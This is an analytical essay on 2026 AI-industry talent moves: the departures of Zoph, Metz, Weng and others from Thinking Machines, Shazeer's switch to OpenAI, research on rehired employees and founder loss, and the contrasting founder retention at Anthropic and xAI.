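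The management above Zoph soon changed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported that in early April Simo went on leave and Brad Lightcap gave up his post as chief operating officer to lead special projects. One of Lightcap's main projects was a joint venture with private equity firms to sell software to businesses, on which he reported directly to Altman. So within three months of arriving, Zoph was working without the executive who had recruited him, and a more senior colleague was leading another effort to reach business customers. Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for business applications, also announced his departure in April.

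Field reported Zoph's own departure on 19 June. OpenAI confirmed it, and Zoph posted a goodbye message on the company's Slack. Neither gave a public reason, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) called the departure unexplained. The reorganisation may have contributed. Zoph may also have wanted to return to research, which his next job makes more plausible.

More senior people followed. Simo stepped down in early July, and Lightcap announced in August that he was leaving to start something new, according to Forlini's *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (2026). By 13 July, 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) had counted at least 11 departures of senior executives and project leaders since April. Three of them had run Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and all three went to Meta. Because so many others left, including several who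 had never worked at Thinking Machines, Zoph's exit is weak evidence about rehired people in particular and better evidence that OpenAI was an unsettled place to work in 2026.

Zoph left OpenAI even though doing so probably meant giving up most of whatever shares it had promised him in January. His terms are not public. Under the common vesting schedule, someone who leaves after five months keeps none of the shares in a new grant. OpenAI's terms were easier, because in December 2025 it stopped making new employees wait six months for their first shares, as the Wall Street Journal reported at the time. Zoph may also have kept shares from his first two years there.

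OpenAI also helps its staff turn shares into cash before the listing. Two former employees told Forlini that many people had made about $10 million each in a recent buyout of employee shares. This helps OpenAI recruit from neolabs, whose shares are harder to sell. But it also makes leaving OpenAI easier, because people can take part of their gains with them.

### A different Google

On 26 August Zoph announced that he was joining Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, as a vice president of research (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, Reuters). He had worked for Google from 2016 to 2022, so this was his second return to a former employer in eight months.

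Google spokesperson Thomas Schoenfelder said that Zoph would bring his experience in reinforcement learning and post-training to the team behind Google's Gemini AI models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Zoph named the same two fields in his own post. 机器之心 noted that he had also been a vice president of research at OpenAI before he left in 2024. He therefore returned to roughly the work and rank he had held before Thinking Machines.

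Two months after leaving one of the jobs closest to customers at OpenAI, Zoph announced a research job, which makes it less clear that he left Thinking Machines for more applied work. That had seemed a possible motive in January, when he, Metz and Schoenholz joined the side of OpenAI that built and sold products. Post-training is still applied research, so he may have wanted to improve products without having to sell them. Or he may have taken the enterprise job mainly because Simo offered it.

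The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* reported that neither side had said much about his work or named his team. It interpreted the hire as an attempt to hold DeepMind's research side together while the rest of the laboratory moved towards products. The statements from Google and Zoph suggest that the hire was instead part of the move towards products, because they mention Gemini, the product DeepMind was reorganising around.

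Google had changed a great deal since Zoph left. His old group, Google Brain, had merged with DeepMind in 2023. On 5 August 2026, three weeks before Zoph's announcement, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Fortune (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. Jeff Dean and Quoc Le left Google the same day to start Discovery Loop with two colleagues. Le had written the first neural architecture search paper with Zoph.

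DeepMind had also become less attractive to the kind of researcher it used to recruit. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites five current and former employees, who gave several reasons for the recent departures, including cash offers from rivals, low morale, and the chance to own OpenAI or Anthropic shares before a listing. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory were "suddenly" asked to build products for Google. Murati had recruited researchers from OpenAI who made much the same complaint. Zoph, who specialised in turning models into usable assistants, may have welcomed Google's shift towards products.

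### Metz and Schoenholz

In *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, published by Axios on 24 August, Fried (2026) cited a source who said Metz had joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. MediaPost reported the move the next day in *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). Metz had been back at OpenAI for about seven months at most. He, Zoph and Schoenholz had held talks with both Meta and OpenAI before choosing OpenAI.

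Schoenholz is the only one of the three who may still be at OpenAI. There is no report that he has left, but he is less well known than the other two and could have changed jobs without any news coverage.

OpenAI had planned for Metz and Schoenholz to report to Zoph, but a week later Zoph was in charge of enterprise sales, and it is unclear whether the arrangement lasted. If it did, Metz lost his manager in June and left within about two months. Axios observed in June that major departures, like major hires, can lead to others. But Zoph and Metz, who had moved together in January, went to different companies in August, so Metz was not simply following Zoph.

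### Noam Shazeer and the $2.7 billion licence

Google had already spent much more to win back a founder. Noam Shazeer, who helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, quit Google in 2021. He ran Character.AI until a 2024 licensing deal returned him to Google, where he became a co-leader of Gemini. The deal also covered some of his colleagues and the company's technology. *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026) puts its reported cost to Google at $2.7 billion.

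On 17 June 2026 Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI, calling it "a difficult decision". Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began and that it had "only" taken ten years. Asianet Newsable reported that Shazeer would oversee research on model architecture. Field's article about Zoph's departure from OpenAI appeared two days later. Both men were founders who had earlier returned to a former employer, Shazeer to Google and Zoph to OpenAI.

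Shazeer stayed at Google for about 22 months after the $2.7 billion deal. That works out to about $120 million a month, but not all of it was for employing him. Google was also paying for the technology and the other researchers, and it paid Character.AI for the licence. Money that goes to a company and its shareholders at the time of a deal does little to keep a founder afterwards. Only money the founder earns by staying gives him a reason to stay, and Shazeer's terms are not public.

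The deal may still have been worth the price. Google's models improved greatly during those 22 months, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI was losing ground to them. Nobody outside Google can say how much of this was due to Shazeer, but a researcher who helps lead two or three generations of a model before leaving may have earned back what the company spent. Meta likewise had Tulloch until the day after it launched its Muse models.

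### Research on rehired employees

Management researchers studying ordinary employees have found mixed evidence on whether rehiring a former employee carries less risk than hiring a stranger. It ought to, because the employer has seen the person's work and the person knows how the company runs.

*Welcome Back?* (Arnold, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2021) compared managers rehired by a large retailer with those promoted from within and those hired from outside. The rehired managers performed about as well as they had before leaving, while the other two groups improved more and tended to outperform them over time. Rehired managers were also more likely to leave than the others, often for reasons similar to those for their first departure, which the retailer had not necessarily addressed.

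*In with the Old?* (Keller, Kehoe and colleagues, 2021) reports a more favourable result. The study followed more than 2,000 rehired employees and more than 10,000 new hires at a large health-care organisation over eight years. The rehired employees performed better, especially in jobs that required a lot of coordination with colleagues. In such jobs it helps to know already whom to ask and how others work.

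The two studies are compatible because a returning employee can start ahead of a newcomer and be overtaken as the newcomer learns. The studies also covered different employers, and only Arnold and colleagues included people promoted from within. Neither study shows whether rehiring causes the difference, because managers choose whom to take back and some former employees never apply.

Keller and colleagues' explanation gives some reason to doubt that Zoph had much of an advantage in either new job. OpenAI gave him work that depended heavily on customers, unlike his earlier work there. At Google he returned to a field he knew, but after four years away and to a merged laboratory with new leadership, so much of what a returning employee usually knows about an organisation would have been out of date. His knowledge of post-training would still have been current, but a new hire with the same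 background would have had it too.

Arnold and colleagues' finding about turnover fits Zoph and Metz better, but that may be a coincidence. A retail manager who returns usually earns an ordinary salary, and at most a few competitors want to hire someone like them. Zoph and Metz could expect offers from several of the world's richest companies at any time. They may have left OpenAI again because they had so many other options, and might have done so even if they had never worked there before. Testing this would require comparing rehired AI researchers with equally sought-after first-time employees at the same laboratory, but there are too few known cases for that comparison to show much.

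Wall Street analysis is closer to AI research in pay and competition, though the study here covers job changes in general, not returns to a former employer. *Can They Take It with Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) tracked 1,052 top-ranked securities analysts at 78 investment banks. Those who changed employers typically performed worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. Analysts who moved with colleagues, or to a bank with better resources, showed no significant decline.

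By that standard the January hires were promising, because three people who knew one another's work went to a company with far more computing power. But the analysts did the same job at their new banks, while Zoph moved from research to sales. Magazines also ranked the analysts every year, which gave outsiders a measure of how good each one was. AI laboratories publish less and less of their work, so outsiders have no comparable measure for Zoph, Metz or Shazeer and can see only how long they stay.

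### Whether incumbents are the stable side

Four founders who left AI start-ups for incumbents have since moved again, although neither company had confirmed the reports of Tulloch's move to Anthropic when they appeared. The Thinking Machines figures below are measured from the company's launch in February 2025.

| Founder | Time at the start-up | Incumbent that hired the founder | Time there | Next employer |
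|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | 8 months | Meta | 11 months | Anthropic (reported) |
| Barret Zoph | 11 months | OpenAI | 5 months | Google |
| Luke Metz | 11 months | OpenAI | About 7 months | Meta |
| Noam Shazeer | About 3 years | Google | 22 months | OpenAI |

Three of the four spent longer at the start-up than at the incumbent that hired them from it. For Zoph and Metz, the difference is larger if their time at Thinking Machines before the launch is included. The table covers prominent people who kept moving, and such moves attract news coverage. Gross, by contrast, was still at Meta in January 2026, seven months after he left Safe Superintelligence. The table therefore cannot establish how often founders leave the incumbents that hire them, but it does show that the incumbents' greater wealth and computing power were not enough to keep these founders.

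The ratio of hires to departures also differs widely among incumbents. The data company Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, and Nolan reported the results. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

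These ratios measure growth as well as retention. If two laboratories each lose 100 people, and one hires 1,000 while the other hires 200, their ratios are 10 to 1 and 2 to 1 although they lost the same number. Zeki's growth figures make it possible to estimate how many people leave:

annual departures as a share of staff at the start of the year = growth rate ÷ (hires per departure − 1)

OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97 per cent a year, and Anthropic's by 152 per cent. That implies annual departures of about 21 per cent at OpenAI and 7 per cent at Anthropic. These estimates are rough, because the growth rates cover several years and the ratios only one, and some of those who leave will have joined that same year. But OpenAI appears to have lost these staff at about three times Anthropic's rate, so "incumbent" is too broad a category to predict whether a company will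 keep its people.

If each of the three people OpenAI hired in January had a one-in-five chance of leaving within a year, and they decided independently, the chance of at least two leaving in that time would be about 10 per cent. Zoph and Metz therefore seem to have left sooner than OpenAI's typical researcher. But they knew each other well and may have influenced each other, and Zeki's data exclude managers and executives such as Zoph.

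Nolan also overstates one of DeepMind's losses. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2 per cent of the people who left DeepMind in the past year and 15.6 per cent of those who joined, which Nolan calls a net loss. With two people joining for each one who left, DeepMind would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost, so it was still growing in Zoph's field before it hired him.

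Incumbents are more stable than neolabs in that they can pay salaries and buy chips for years without raising money from new investors. Founders may value that stability, but it does not guarantee that staff will stay. Axios noted that frequent departures interrupt projects, unsettle other employees and leave companies repeatedly paying for the same small group of people. OpenAI had to replace its head of enterprise sales after five months, in a year when it had made enterprise sales a priority.

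Verdict's description holds up better for incumbents as a group. When the four founders moved again, each went to another incumbent rather than starting a company, joining a neolab or returning to the start-up they had left. But while incumbents were hiring founders from slightly older companies, they were also losing people to new ones. Dean and Le left Google to start Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round.

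## Lilian Weng's return to OpenAI and the condition of Thinking Machines afterwards

Lilian Weng's last day at Thinking Machines Lab was 28 July 2026, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had rehired her. She was the fourth of the six co-founders to leave, after Tulloch, Zoph and Metz. But the company had about five times as many staff as at its launch, and it had released its first model two weeks before she left. By late 2026 there was some evidence of how losing founders had affected the company, whereas in January there had been only forecasts.

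### Weng's departure

Weng told colleagues that "consistent stress and workload" had exceeded what her health could sustain, according to Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026). Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026) dates her letter to 27 July and adds that she hoped not to be a co-founder in her next job. At OpenAI she was to lead a senior team supporting research across the company, including work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build better ones. Her interests had already shifted toward this work at Thinking Machines.

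All four co-founders who left Thinking Machines went first to a former employer, Tulloch to Meta and the other three to OpenAI. All six founders had worked at OpenAI, so any of them who joined it would count as returning, which makes the pattern less striking.

Weng's stated reason is not among the three that Kahn and Goldman proposed in January, which were pay, computing power and the lack of products. A founder who no longer wants a founder's responsibilities won't stay for slower vesting or more chips. A large laboratory can offer a senior research job without responsibility for the whole company. A neolab can try to offer the same, but it has fewer people to take over the founder's other work.

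Murati and Schulman were the only remaining co-founders. Murati was still running the company in November, and nobody has reported that Schulman has left. News outlets reported Weng's exit within two days and would very likely have reported his too, so both were probably still there in early December 2026.

### More staff, but fewer of the first ones

Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026) examined LinkedIn profiles in May and found that 13 of the 42 people on the founding team had left. Meta had hired seven of them, OpenAI five and xAI one. Weng's exit brought the total to at least 14, a third of the team. TNW had written in April that the company had lost the majority of the team it was built around, but it listed only nine departures, and even 14 is well short of a majority. Стаценко's statement in November that a third of the team had gone presumably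 referred to this founding group, not the whole staff.

The whole staff had grown from about 30 at the launch to more than 150. If 29 of the 42 were still there in May, they made up less than a fifth of the company. The rest had joined later, and many of them had never worked under Tulloch, Zoph or Metz.

Thinking Machines was still hiring people whom its competitors wanted, which headcount alone doesn't show. It recruited Kenny Yu from TBD Lab, the small group at Meta that Tulloch had joined. When Business Insider asked Carina Hong, who runs the AI mathematics company Axiom Math, which company tried hardest to poach her researchers, she named Thinking Machines.

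Vesting helps explain why so many early employees left in 2026. Many of the founding staff reached their one-year cliff, when their first shares vested, early in the year. Three people familiar with the matter said this was a natural time to consider outside offers, since staff could now leave with some equity. One former employee said some offers to founding members were worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Sam Agre, a recruiter, sent less senior staff messages promising $1.5 million in cash "and up", more than three times the $350,000 to $475,000 salaries the company advertised for engineers.

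Thinking Machines responded in March by advertising for someone to redesign how it grants shares. Dan Walter, a pay consultant, told Business Insider that some people in that field now want a five-year cliff, meaning that no shares would vest before then. That would make leaving early very costly, but it would also make joining unattractive, because a researcher would have to give up immediate, saleable shares at Meta for shares that might be worth nothing in year four and that they would lose if they left before year five.

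### The $50 billion round

Thinking Machines never announced the funding round at a $50 billion valuation it had been discussing since November 2025. On 3 September 2026, The Information reported new talks at a pre-investment valuation of at least $40 billion. It first wrote that the company wanted to raise at least $1 billion. It soon changed the figure to between $5 billion and $6 billion, as Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, but most other outlets kept the old number. Accel was in talks to lead the round, and Nvidia would supply about half the money.

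The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had briefed the institutions that invest in its funds. They are therefore better sourced than most rumours, but the firm was also giving its backers good news about one of its largest investments. On 6 November Стаценко described the company as still preparing to raise $5 billion. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* reports that the company had launched the round the day before and that the $50 billion talks had broken down, but it is a weak source because the page carries a notice that an AI model generated the text. There was no report by early December that the round had closed.

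The new valuation was lower than the earlier $50 billion, but it isn't clear by how much, because the earlier figure could have been pre-money or post-money. The new valuation was $40 billion pre-money, or $45 billion to $46 billion post-money with the $5 billion to $6 billion in cash included. The drop was a fifth if the $50 billion was pre-money, or about a tenth if it was post-money.

Other AI companies' valuations had risen in the meantime. OpenAI's went from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026, so even a small fall in Thinking Machines' valuation left it behind the market. Losing founders may have contributed to this. But Heath had reported that the company was struggling to raise money before Zoph and Metz resigned, and by September investors also had to consider a model the company had trained itself.

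The company needed money for computing. Salaries were unlikely to exhaust the $2 billion from the seed round, since paying 150 people $475,000 each costs about $71 million a year, less than 4 per cent of the total.

### Computing agreements

In March 2026, Nvidia and Thinking Machines announced a multiyear partnership under which Thinking Machines would use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems from 2027. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia, already a shareholder, also invested an undisclosed sum. In April, according to TechCrunch, Thinking Machines signed an agreement worth billions of dollars to expand its use of Google's cloud, including machines built on Nvidia's GB300 chips. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that the company trained at least one of its own models on GB300 systems that year.

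These agreements came two and three months after half the co-founders had left, and they were likely to ease the chip shortage that Kahn and Goldman had thought a neolab might face. Like Nvidia's later investment in Safe Superintelligence, they are a fairly good sign for the company's research, though the suppliers also had chips and cloud services to sell. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, much of it for Nvidia's own products. Thinking Machines could not possibly have bought that capacity, though it could rent it. If Nvidia invests up to $3 billion in the new round, it may get much of the money back as payment for computing.

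### Interaction models and Inkling

In January, the voice assistant and the models that The Decoder had mentioned were still plans. The first sign of the voice technology came on 11 May, when the company announced what it calls an interaction model. Most voice assistants wait for a person to finish before replying, but this one is meant to handle interruptions and translate while someone is still speaking. The company planned to release it more widely before the end of the year. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that Murati showed it again in June, in her first appearance in 18 months.

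On 15 July the company released Inkling, an open-weight model it had trained from scratch. Inkling was meant partly to do slower reasoning in the background while an interaction model kept up the conversation. Two more models followed by November. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each piece of text and so cost less to run than their size suggests.

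| Model | Released | Total parameters | Parameters in use at once | Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion | – |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July 2026 | 276 billion | 12 billion | 13 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |

Thinking Machines Lab was unusually frank about Inkling's performance, writing that it was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". In the company's own figures, Inkling scored 54.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, against 62.1 for the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 and 80.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Inkling did better on safety, refusing more harmful requests about weapons and violence than any other open-weight model in the company's comparison.

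The company presented Inkling as a good base for customers who want to train a model further on Tinker, its fine-tuning service. Tinker could then offer the company's own model alongside those of other developers. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that businesses can also run an open-weight model on machines they control, with more control over costs than most closed models allow. The strategy is sensible for a company that can't outspend OpenAI, though Thinking Machines has not disclosed how much revenue it brings in.

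Inkling-Small came out two days after Weng's last day. The company had already previewed it alongside Inkling, so its release is not evidence of how the research went without her. Inkling 2 Small is better evidence, because much of the work on it probably took place after three founders had left, and some of it after the fourth had.

Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the model 31 points on an index that combines many tests, 18 more than Inkling-Small and the same as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at a high reasoning setting. On the rankings of early November, it would be the best open-weight model from outside China once the company released the weights. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab said it planned to release them a week later, after outside safety tests.

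Part of the improvement came from using a larger model and generating more text. Inkling 2 Small has twice as many parameters as Inkling-Small and produced about 150,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, four times as many. On one knowledge test, its rate of false answers was 27 per cent, down from 61 for Inkling-Small, mainly because it attempted 53 per cent of the questions instead of 77. Its accuracy was only two points higher.

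Thinking Machines' own comparison covers six coding and research tests. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, came first on four of them, while Inkling 2 Small came second on four and third on two. Inkling 2 Small beat Meta's Muse Spark Open on all five tests that list scores for both. Meta had by then hired at least seven of Thinking Machines' founding team. The comparison is not quite fair to Meta, because Thinking Machines chose the tests and Muse Spark Open may not be Meta's best model. Still, Thinking Machines had not fallen behind Meta in open-weight models.

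### The forecasts of January

Coverage in January was pessimistic. Woo and Palazzolo wrote in *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation* that the timing "couldn't have been more awkward". Siegler thought a quick funding announcement or an acquihire was likely, but nobody bought the company, and although Nvidia invested in March, the large round was still unfinished in November. Sarah Wang's prediction of a recovery was more accurate.

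Survival until December 2026 is fairly weak evidence, though, because a company with 150 employees and most of $2 billion can carry on for a while whether or not its research is any good. The models are stronger evidence, since the company had released none of its own before the departures and has released three since. It may have released them later, or made them weaker, than it would have with Zoph and Metz, but nobody can compare Inkling with the version they would have helped to build.

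### What founder deaths show

Economists have the same difficulty with ordinary companies. Founders often leave because a company is already in trouble, so comparing companies whose founders left with those whose founders stayed does not isolate the effect of the departure.

In a hypothetical group of 100 start-ups, half are healthy, half are struggling, and a founder's departure does no harm. A healthy company has a 20 per cent chance of failing and a 10 per cent chance of losing its founder. A struggling one has a 60 per cent chance of failing and a 40 per cent chance of losing its founder. On average, 25 companies lose their founders, 20 of them struggling, and 13 of the 25 fail (52 per cent). Of the 75 that keep their founders, 27 fail (36 per cent). Losing a founder seems to raise the failure rate by 16 percentage points, although in this example it has no effect.

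Founder deaths avoid most of this problem, because poor sales rarely cause them. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), by Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide, compares more than 500 young Norwegian companies whose founder and majority owner had died with similar companies whose founders had lived. Four years after the death, sales were about 60 per cent lower than at the comparison companies, and employment was about 17 per cent lower. The companies were also roughly 20 per cent less likely to survive. The effects were larger where the founder had more education and experience, which matters for companies built around researchers.

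The method isn't perfect, since a long illness can hurt a company before the founder dies. But the effects are large and lasted for years, so it is hard to argue that founders are generally easy to replace.

Becker and Hvide studied founders who owned most of a usually small business, and many of them must also have been its main salesperson and manager. The nearest equivalent at Thinking Machines is Murati, who controls the board, recruits the staff and deals with investors, and she has stayed. Losing one of six specialists should do less damage than losing such a founder, though losing four might do considerable damage.

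*Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, by Joonkyu Choi, Nathan Goldschlag, John Haltiwanger and J. Daniel Kim, uses linked employer and worker records to examine what happened to American start-ups after a founder or a first-year employee died prematurely. Start-ups that lost an early employee were smaller than comparable ones for at least ten years. Losing a founder had a larger effect, but the effect of losing an early employee grew with time. Choi and co-authors attribute this to knowledge of how the company works, which its first staff develop together and a newcomer can't bring from elsewhere.

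That makes the departure of 14 of the 42 founding team members more worrying than it looks from the headcount alone. It also means that December 2026 may be too early to see the damage, since most of them left less than a year before.

A resignation affects a company differently from a death. Someone who resigns can hand over their work and answer former colleagues' questions, but may also take what they know to a competitor and recruit others. OpenAI gained a researcher from a rival when it hired Zoph, whereas no competitor gains a researcher through a death. Studies of deaths may therefore underestimate the harm when a direct competitor hires a founder, and overestimate it when a founder leaves on good terms after a long handover.

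*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), by Michael Ewens and Matt Marx, examines another kind of departure, in which investors replace a founder with an outside executive. In a simple comparison, start-ups that had replaced a founder did worse. Ewens and Marx suspected that investors mostly replace founders when a company is doing badly, as in the example of the 100 start-ups, so they looked for a factor that affected whether founders were replaced but did not otherwise affect the companies.

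Ewens and Marx used changes in non-compete law in 14 American states between 1995 and 2016. When a state makes non-compete clauses easier to enforce, fewer experienced executives are free to change jobs, and investors find it harder to replace a founder. Ewens and Marx compared start-ups before and after these changes to estimate the effect of replacements that depended on the supply of executives. The estimated effect of replacing a founder on performance changed from negative to positive.

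This is consistent with the research on deaths, because nobody chooses when a founder dies, whereas investors replace a founder when they think someone else would do better, and they usually have a successor in mind. Zoph's exit falls between the two, since Murati dismissed him and named Chintala as his successor the same day, but he had already been planning to leave. California's ban on non-compete clauses left OpenAI free to hire Zoph, but it also makes it easier for Thinking Machines to recruit replacements from its competitors.

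### Losing founders and failing as a company

Commentators who called companies like Thinking Machines fragile could have meant that the founders were likely to leave or that the companies were likely to fail. Thinking Machines was fragile in the first sense, since it lost four of its six co-founders within 18 months of launching, but it had not failed by December 2026.

The three companies that Verdict discussed, Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and H Company, had 14 co-founders between them, and nine had left by the end of July 2026. None of the three has closed or been sold. They are not a fair sample, and all three had enough cash to survive a bad year, but they show that a neolab can lose most of its founders and continue to build models and attract investors.

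A company can also fail without losing any founders, and survival does not mean it has met its goals. Thinking Machines wanted to build frontier models, but its best model so far only matches one of Google's smaller, cheaper ones. The loss of Zoph and Metz might explain part of that gap, but so might the extra years and far greater number of chips that OpenAI and Google have had.

Investors who bought shares in July 2025 paid for a team of six co-founders, two of whom remain. But if the new round closes at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, their $2 billion stake will be worth about $6.7 billion on paper. An investor who sold in January because the founders were leaving would have missed that gain. Anyone buying at $40 billion is relying much more on people who joined after the launch.

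## Anthropic and xAI: opposite records, and how common founder departures are

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders are still there after almost six years, while all eleven people who started xAI with Elon Musk left within about three. Both companies drew most of their founders from the same few laboratories and reached valuations in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Comparing them is therefore a useful way to test the causes that commentators proposed in January.

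### Anthropic's founders after the stock market listing

In late November, after listing its shares, Anthropic still had all its co-founders, as it had when Sources counted them in January. In October, the prospectus for its public share sale had named the founders as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) counted seven on 19 November, the day of the listing. Five days later, The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) described seven former OpenAI employees as leading the company. No departure had been reported by early December.

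Anthropic may have an eighth founder. Ben Mann helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI, left with the others and has worked at Anthropic since it began in January 2021. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company called him a co-founder on 14 October 2026, then left him out of the founders' group in its prospectus twelve days later. A spokesperson said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" and that his role had not changed. Whether or not Mann is counted, none of Anthropic's founders has left. But founder counts can mislead, because a company could appear to have kept all its founders by dropping people from the list after they left. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and Dario Amodei was already counting seven in 2024.

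### Why Anthropic's founders may have stayed

One explanation is shared purpose. ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) says Anthropic's founders broke away from OpenAI with their own ideas about how to develop AI. They left more or less as a group, which probably selected for people who already agreed with one another. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they mean to keep the pledge, a competitor's pay offer should not tempt them much.

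Other companies had a stated purpose and lost founders anyway. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a public mission, Safe Superintelligence has a very definite purpose, and xAI set out to understand the universe. How strongly founders share a purpose is also hard to measure, except by whether they stay. Even at Anthropic, purpose may be a better explanation for why the founders stayed than for why later recruits do. A source told Axios that Amodei was worried about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission.

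The Anthropic founders' earlier work together is easier to check. Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei, with six others, wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which described how language models improve with more data, parameters and computing. In *The Founder's Dilemmas* (2012), the management researcher Noam Wasserman reported that founding teams of former colleagues were more stable than teams of friends or relatives. Each additional friendship or family tie within a team raised the rate at which co-founders left by almost 30 per cent. Anthropic fits the finding about colleagues, though two of its founders are brother and sister. But nearly all the founders of Thinking Machines had also been colleagues at OpenAI, and that didn't keep them together.

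Anthropic's seven founders also divided their shares unusually evenly. Amodei has said they split the company fairly equally, and The Information reported that each owns about the same amount, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. An even split removes one cause of resentment, but founders may still leave. Tuyls left H Company within months, although he held the same stake as Kantor and Sifre.

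Those shares also rose in value. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, more than thirteen times the $1.5 billion that Meta reportedly offered Tulloch. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, which valued the company at $1.27 trillion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). On those figures, each founder owned a little under 2 per cent of the company.

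Vesting makes it doubtful that the founders stayed for the $20 billion. On the common four-year schedule, shares they received in January 2021 would have finished vesting in January 2025. After that, a founder could have left for Meta and kept all of them as they rose in value. The original shares were therefore a reason to stay mainly in the first four years, when they were worth far less. Anthropic may have granted the founders new shares since, and a founder might also fear that leaving would hurt the price.

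Founders who leave may also give up some control. Just before its listing, Anthropic created a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The share belongs to a company whose only initial members are the seven founders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as leaving the founders in charge indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. At Thinking Machines, only Murati had extra board votes. Because Anthropic created the special share just before the listing, it cannot explain why the founders stayed for the previous five years.

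### Success as a reason to stay

Founder retention can be a result of a company's success as well as a cause of it. By 2026 Anthropic had computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, so a founder who wanted to train large models had little to gain by leaving.

Anthropic's early years are more informative. It raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, together about a third of what Thinking Machines later raised in its seed round, and it had no product until it released its Claude assistant to customers in March 2023. None of its founders left during that period. Something other than wealth, chips and customers must have kept them together, and the obvious candidates are shared purpose and trust.

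But researchers also had fewer tempting alternatives then. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Meta began making offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars only in 2025. By March of that year, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Its founders never had to choose, as Tulloch did, between an enormous offer and shares in a company that had almost nothing to show. Some of them might have left if they had received such offers when Anthropic was at that stage.

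Anthropic's listing will be another test of whether its founders stay, because once they can turn $20 billion into cash, none of them will have a financial reason to work. Companies usually bar founders and staff from selling shares for some months after going public, and in early December 2026 Anthropic had been public for about two weeks.

### The eleven departures from xAI

Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with eleven co-founders. The early team's previous employers included DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Tesla (Fortune, 2023). All eleven co-founders had reportedly left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). *SpaceX and xAI*, an organisation chart by Wayt (2026) for The Information, confirmed in May that every co-founder besides Musk had left.

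| Founder | Came from | Left xAI | Known destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Mid-2024 | OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | February 2025 | Morph, then his own company, Math Inc. |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind and OpenAI | August 2025 | His own venture firm, then River AI |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft | January 2026 | – |
| Tony Wu | Google | 9 February 2026 | – |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | 10 February 2026 | – |
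| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind | 26 February 2026 | – |
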